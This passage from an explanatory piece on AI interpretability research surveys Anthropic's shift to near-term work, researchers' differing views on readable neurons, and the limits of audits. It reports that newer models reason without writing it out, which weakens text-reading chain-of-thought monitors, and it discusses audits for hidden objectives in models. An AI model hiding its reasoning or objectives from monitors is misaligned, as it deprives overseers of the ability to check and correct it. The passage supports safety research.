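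A year later, Anthropic announced a shift towards work that should help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, for more specific reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their reasoning, monitors that read only text will catch less. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

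Lindsey also cites the growing need to investigate harm that models have already done. Current tools are better suited to this than to certifying a model as safe, because investigators start with a known action and can test explanations of it. Tools that translate activations into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

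Cammarata is more hopeful about detailed understanding. If most neurons are readable as they are, researchers can study a network directly, using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of weights. Readable neurons would make the first step of an audit easier and the labels more trustworthy, but the auditor would still have to find out how neurons combine and whether an explanation holds on new prompts.

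Other researchers doubt that the change is so large. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, including several replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings, although there is no agreed way to measure this. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how important combinations of neurons are.

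Nanda's view changed in the other direction. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". In the May 2025 essay, Nanda did not expect any current approach to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. The pessimism therefore applies to behavioural tests as well as to interpretability, which Nanda still considers worth funding as one of several defences.

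On this view, an audit that halves the probability of a hidden objective is worth having, even though the audit alone could not justify trusting a model. It adds more if it catches problems that other checks miss. Reading activations has an advantage here because most other checks depend on what a model writes and does.
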